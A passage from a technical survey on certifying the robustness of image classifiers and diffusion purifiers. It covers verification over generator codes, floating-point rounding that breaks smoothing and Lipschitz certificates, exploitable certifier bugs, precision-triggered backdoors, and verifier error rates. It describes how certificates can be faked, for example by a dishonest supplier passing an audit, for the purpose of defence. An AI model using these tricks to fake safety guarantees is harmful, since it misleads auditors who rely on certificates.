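All of these proofs start from one chosen image. Fijalkow and Gupta instead define global robustness in terms of a randomly drawn code and the codes near it. Checking it means drawing many codes and running an ordinary verifier around each. With 10,000 codes, the estimated probability of robustness is accurate to about one percentage point.

In 2019, a single check took from dozens of seconds to a few minutes. At one minute each, 10,000 checks take about a week, so the researchers could have analysed one classifier but not compared several. Instead, they searched for counterexamples by starting from a random code and following the gradient through the joined network. Finding generated 8s that a classifier would mistake for 3s took less than a minute.

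A result of this kind could depend heavily on the generator. To test this, Fijalkow and Gupta trained two GANs on separate halves of a larger digit collection, with about 17,000 images of each digit in each half. The two GANs gave similar accuracy for every classifier. This suggests that the particular training images matter little, but both GANs used the same training procedure and might share its shortcomings.

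### Which real images the guarantee covers

Strictly, a proof over $S(x)$ covers only images that the generator makes, and a real foggy photograph is almost never exactly one of them. Wong and Kolter proved a result that narrows this gap. As Wu and colleagues describe it, if the autoencoder's training loss is low enough, then with high probability a real variant $\tilde x$ of $x$ has a code $z$ such that

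$$\|z\|_2\le\alpha\quad\text{and}\quad\|G(x,\;\mu(x)+z\,\sigma(x))-\tilde x\|\le\beta$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the loss. The loss must be low on average over all real pairs of clean and changed images, not just the training set, and a defender can only estimate that average from samples. Wu and colleagues accept that the assumptions may fail in practice. Because the result depends on an average, it gives no guarantee for a particular photograph that an attacker has picked.

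Even where the result applies, the proof must hold for a $\delta$ of at least $\alpha$, and the values of $\delta$ that Wu and colleagues could prove are small. With a single latent variable, a $\delta$ of 0.157 covers about 12% of the variants that the generator would produce at random. The competition's version of the shear network has 792 inputs, of which 784 are the pixels of the fixed image and eight are latent variables. With eight latent variables, the same $\delta$ covers less than one variant in ten million, so the certified images are all close to the average variant.

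The classifier also has to tolerate the distance $\beta$ between the real image and the generated one. Letting every pixel vary separately by a small amount would bring back the thousands of input variables that the latent code had removed. Using a known Lipschitz constant $L$ for the classifier takes less computation. The verifier already computes a lower bound, over all the codes, on the correct label's lead. If that bound exceeds $\sqrt2\,L\beta$, the label also holds for every image within an $\ell_2$ distance $\beta$ of a generated one. With $L=1$, the lead must exceed about 0.14 when $\beta=0.1$, and about 2.8 when a blurry generator raises $\beta$ to 2.

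### What this offers a projection defence

A projection defence doesn't have this coverage problem, because its classifier receives only images of the form $G(z)$, never real photographs. A proof about generated images therefore applies to exactly the inputs that the classifier receives.

The classifier has to be right on every generated image within some distance $r$ of the clean image $x$, where $r$ comes from the projection distance bound. The verifier therefore has to show that no allowed code $z$ satisfies both

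$$\|G(z)-x\|_2\le r\quad\text{and}\quad f(G(z))\ne y$$

This is verification over latent codes with one extra constraint, on the image in the middle of the joined network. A separate limit on each pixel would be linear but useless for a typical $r$. With $r=1.7$, each pixel could differ from the clean one by up to 1.7, and pixel values only run from 0 to 1. The verifier therefore has to work with the squared distance itself. Current tools can handle squares. For example, α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 queries in a competition benchmark on electrical power grids that contains quadratic functions.

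The number of codes is a much bigger obstacle. Wu and colleagues verified a small ball of codes, Mirman and colleagues verified a line, and the cGAN queries covered small ranges of five inputs. A projection defence may return any code that its search can reach, so the proof has to start from the whole allowed range. Halving each of five ranges gives 32 boxes, but halving each of 100 gives about $10^{30}$. Many boxes would drop out early because every image in them is provably further than $r$ from $x$, but there is no guarantee that enough would. A designer could shorten the code to reduce the number of boxes, but the generator would then match clean images less closely, which increases $r$ and brings more wrong images within $r$ of $x$.

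A failed proof would still be useful. In the example with two lines in the plane, clean data did not reveal the stray sliver, but a verifier searching the codes would return a code that produces it. The designer could then retrain the generator or exclude that region of codes.

A successful proof would show that every generated image near $x$ gets the right label. The defender would still have to prove that the gradient descent search returns one of those images, or measure the distance between each input and the image returned for it and reject inputs where that distance is too large.

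## From a proof about a network to a guarantee about running software

The theorems behind these certificates treat pixels, weights and scores as real numbers. Computers store them in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to $2^{24}$ gives $2^{24}$ again, so the order of a sum can change its result:

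$$(2^{24}+1)-2^{24}=0,\qquad(2^{24}-2^{24})+1=1$$

Such errors are usually tiny, but an attacker needs only one input in the ball for which they change the label.

### How rounding breaks a smoothing certificate

Randomized smoothing is vulnerable to this problem through its noise, even though its theorem holds for any voting function. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and the noise for one pixel is 0.0123. Added to a black pixel, with value 0, it gives 0.0123. Added to a pixel of 0.824, it gives 0.836, and the last digit of the noise is lost. The surviving digits therefore reveal which pixel value the noise was added to.

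*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) builds a classifier that exploits this. The classifier subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back, and returns label 1 if the result is exactly the input. Noisy copies of 210/255 passed this test almost every time, and noisy copies of 0 passed 46% of the time. With noise of 0.5 and 100,000 copies, smoothing certified that every input within 1.26 of 210/255 gets label 1. The certificate is wrong because the smoothed classifier gives label 0 to the input 0, which is only 0.82 away.

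The smoothing proof assumes that the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily. In floating point, with 3,072 colour values to compare, the exact values hardly overlap. Voráček and Hein used this to build a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, although each image had an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest supplier could use such a classifier to pass an audit on a known test set.

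Their repair rounds each noisy pixel to a whole brightness step. The program draws the rounded noise directly from a table of exact probabilities, using random integers, so it never adds noise to the image in floating point. The rounding counts as part of the voting function, so the theorem applies again. On CIFAR-10 this raised the time per certificate from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds when all the test images shared one set of noise samples, and to 31.70 seconds with fresh noise for each image.

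The repair changed certified accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points for the ordinary classifier in the main comparison. The published figures for smoothed purifiers are therefore probably about right, but anyone who has to rely on a certificate should use the repaired version, since it affects accuracy so little.

### Adversarial examples at the edge of the radius

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked certificates for unmodified test images. They moved each image almost exactly to the limit of its certified radius and then tried many neighbouring floating-point values. In one test, they first found an adversarial example and then checked whether a verifier would certify the original image as robust at exactly that distance. For an ordinarily trained digit classifier with 100 hidden units, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming wrongly certified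 1,531 of 9,671 images. Against randomized smoothing on MNIST, the attack succeeded on up to 21.11% of images.

The problem is less serious than these rates make it seem. In the neural network tests, Jin and colleagues also measured distance in floating point, so some of the adversarial images may lie just outside the certified ball. For linear classifiers, they also ran a stricter test with a guaranteed upper limit on the distance, and the highest success rate on digits fell from 23.24% to 0.16%.

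No fixed safety margin subtracted from every radius is always large enough, because the error grows with the number of operations and the size of the values. In one constructed linear model, it reached about 1,000. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic with outward rounding, in which every lower limit rounds down and every upper limit rounds up. With three digits, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. Using the lower end of the final interval as the radius cut the attack's success on random linear classifiers to zero.

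### Bugs in a Lipschitz certifier

A certifier can also contain ordinary programming errors. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three exploitable faults in a Lipschitz certifier by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson.

The most damaging fault was in the calculation of the Lipschitz constant. The program repeatedly multiplied a vector by a layer's weights and rescaled it to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, it added $10^{-9}$ to the length, which made the estimate far too small for layers with tiny weights. An attacker can create such a layer by repeatedly halving its weights and doubling the next layer's, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. Tobler and colleagues did this to an ordinary digit classifier. The certifier reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.58, but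 they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

Another fault affected inputs whose class scores are all equal. The program was supposed to exclude the winning label from the rivals, but it excluded every label whose score equalled the winner's. With all scores tied, no rivals remained, and the program certified the input at any radius. Such an input lies on the boundary between labels, so its true radius is zero. An attacker who knows the weights can find one by gradient descent. The remaining fault was a rounding error that turned the Lipschitz constants of networks with extremely small weights into 0, so the program again certified everything.

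Even without these bugs, the method for estimating the constant was unsuitable. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues note that this concern applies to several ways of building Lipschitz networks. They add that LipNeXt uses reduced precision during training to keep its matrices length-preserving, so its constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. If rounding left each of 50 layers with a constant of 1.001 instead of 1, the product of their constants could reach 1.05.

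Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check proofs that code meets its specification. Their program approaches the constant from above and uses exact fractions, so it never rounds a bound in the unsafe direction. Calculating the constants took 17 minutes for a digit classifier and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but certifying each output then took about 8 milliseconds. On the digit classifier, the program certified 95.74% of test images at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified program.

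The verified certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, so it can't certify a convolutional purifier. Its CIFAR-10 classifier had 57.7% accuracy and 35.95% certified accuracy at radius 0.141. The proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra and describes the network in real arithmetic, although the network runs in floating point.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether that last gap matters. On the original networks, he found false certificates only at radii between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$. A search over ordinary 8-bit images at the normal radii found none.

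He then added a bias of one million to every unit in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. Near one million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so the calculation loses small differences before the biases cancel. The classifier was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier still certified 9,549 images at radius 0.3. At least 24 of these certificates were false. For a CIFAR-10 classifier altered in the same way, at least 370 certificates (7.9%) were false. Strictly, Tobler and colleagues' proof does not cover networks with biases, but the false certificates at tiny radii do not depend on biases.

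Murray's own certifier adds a limit on the rounding error. If $m$ is the measured lead over a rival label and $L$ bounds how fast that lead can change, it requires

$$m>L\epsilon+E_{\text{centre}}+E_{\text{ball}}$$

where the last two terms bound the rounding error at the certified image and anywhere in the ball around it. This rejected every certificate he had refuted and still took milliseconds per image. A proof assistant checked the theory, but not the Python program that implements it. With 16-bit numbers, the error limits grew too large to certify anything useful, which matters for purifiers because diffusion models often run in 16-bit formats to save time and memory.

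### The same network on another machine

Two computers can run a network with identical weights and get different scores. Libraries add numbers in different orders on different hardware, and the order can even change with batch size, the number of images processed together. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid backdoors in a digit classifier that respond to such differences in arithmetic. One backdoor used the sum $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ to detect 32-bit arithmetic. The classifier was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit. Another version, run in PyTorch on a graphics card, was 0.11% accurate on single images and 98.11% on batches of ten.

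Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier set-ups, and none caught the precision backdoor or the hardest of the order-based backdoors. The backdoors are deliberate, so the result is weak evidence of how often an honestly trained network changes its answers between machines. But it does show that a proof about a supplier's weights can't be treated as a proof about the service that runs them.

A verifier can extend its proof to the running software by following the deployed system's exact order of operations and precision, if that system is deterministic. Murray's error bound is more convenient for small networks because it holds for any order of addition within a layer's sums, but it assumes a particular number format and standard rounding.

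### How often verifiers are wrong

The 2026 verification competition provides a rare count of errors across many tools. On the main track's 3,373 queries, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or reported an attack without a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Queries settled | Incorrect or missing counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
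| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |

These counts include errors other than false proofs. Agate, for example, had a late bug that corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out. The counts can also miss false proofs. When tools disagree, the one that reports an attack has to produce it, so a false proof goes unnoticed if every tool misses the attack.

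Ladner and colleagues also tightened the rules for checking counterexamples. Suppose the correct label always scores higher than a wrong one, but sometimes by only 0.00005. The robustness property is true, yet a checker with a tolerance of 0.0001 would accept a counterexample to it. Earlier competitions allowed such tolerances, so a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct. In 2026, a submitted input had to satisfy its limits exactly, and the organisers ran it through fixed versions of the software on a CPU. A counterexample that worked only within a tolerance of 0.0001 on the outputs still earned points but could not invalidate another tool's proof. The reference run also uses floating point, so borderline results can still depend on the machine.

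Two benchmarks exist mainly to expose unsound verifiers. SoundnessBench has 60 queries, some with planted counterexamples that are hard to find with gradient attacks. The other has 100 networks built from logic puzzles, and its designer knew the correct answers in advance. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore scoring tools against known answers in future competitions, which would catch a false proof even when no tool finds a counterexample.

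### Proofs that another program can check

A user can check a counterexample by running the network on it. To make the opposite answer checkable, a verifier can write out its reasoning for a separate, much simpler program. The clamp from the discussion of bound propagation gives a small example. Its input lies between 0.8 and 1.4, and an attack would need an output of at most 0.5. The written proof has two cases:

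- If $x\le1$, the output is $x$. An attack would need $x\ge0.8$ and $x\le0.5$, which is impossible.
- If $x\ge1$, the output is 1. An attack would need $1\le0.5$, which is impossible.

The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and that each ends in a contradiction. These checks don't depend on how the verifier chose the cases, so a bug in the verifier's search cannot make a false proof pass.

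A proof for a real network has the same form but can have far more cases. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* explains that recording all the cases takes a lot of memory and requires verifiers to switch off some optimisations. It proposes merging similar neurons into a smaller network, proving the property there, and adding a second proof that the smaller network covers everything the original can do. This should shorten the proofs, but the paper includes no implementation or measurements. Ladner and colleagues call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal for the competition.

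There is not yet a deterministic proof to record for a large diffusion purifier. An auditor can instead check a smoothing certificate by drawing fresh noise and repeating the vote, which takes as long as producing the original certificate. Neither kind of check removes the rounding problem, since a proof checker still checks a statement about real numbers unless the proof explicitly covers rounding.

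### Matching the deployed purifier to the certified one

A purification pipeline has more settings that can drift than a plain classifier does. The table lists likely changes between a research-style certification run and a deployed service, and what a deployer should record.

| Setting | Certification run | Likely change in deployment | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler and steps | Fixed by the research code | Faster sampler or fewer steps | Sampler, step schedule, noise level, exact weights |
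| Noisy copies | 10,000 to 100,000 | About 100, or only one | Number of copies, voting and abstention rules |
| Random source | Fixed seed | Fresh numbers for each request | Generator, seeding, which draws images share |
| Precision | 32-bit | 16-bit | Number format of each component |
| Hardware and batches | Many copies of one image | Mixed requests in small batches | Hardware, library versions, batch sizes |
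| Preprocessing | Images already the right size | Decoding, resizing, cropping | Each operation, and where noise enters |

Using fewer copies for prediction is legitimate if the system abstains when the vote is close. But changing the sampler creates a new voting function that nobody has certified, so the guarantee no longer applies.

A change in precision also creates a new function, but its effect on a smoothing certificate is easy to bound. If switching to 16-bit arithmetic changes the label on 1% of an image's noisy copies, the winning share falls by at most 1 percentage point. With noise of 0.5 and a share of 90%, the radius could fall from 0.64 to 0.61. If all 100,000 copies had agreed, it could fall from 1.91 to 1.16, because large radii depend on an almost unanimous vote.

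Random numbers need care because the votes must be independent. If the purifier uses the same internal random draw for all 1,000 copies in a batch, 100,000 votes contain only 100 independent draws, and the usual confidence interval is invalid. Voráček and Hein could safely reuse one set of smoothing noise for all their test images because the images did not depend on it. A service that used the same 100 noise samples for every request would be vulnerable, because an attacker who learned them could search for an image that produces the attacker's chosen result with those samples.

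Preprocessing can change the size of the guarantee. The certified radius applies to the image as it is when the noise is added. If the service first doubles an image's width and height by repeating each pixel, every perturbation becomes twice as long in $\ell_2$ distance, so a certified radius of 0.5 guarantees a radius of only 0.25 on the submitted image. If the service instead shrinks the image by averaging blocks of four pixels, the same certificate covers a radius of at least 1.0.

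The safest approach is to certify the deployed software by sending the noisy copies through the same code, number format and hardware that will handle requests. With smoothing, small variations from the order of addition don't invalidate the guarantee if they are independent between copies and have the same distribution in deployment. A deterministic proof has to cover each variation explicitly. The deployer would have to repeat the certification after any change to the sampler, libraries or hardware. At the speed of Carlini and colleagues' one-shot pipeline, certifying 300 CIFAR-10 images would take about ten hours on one graphics card.
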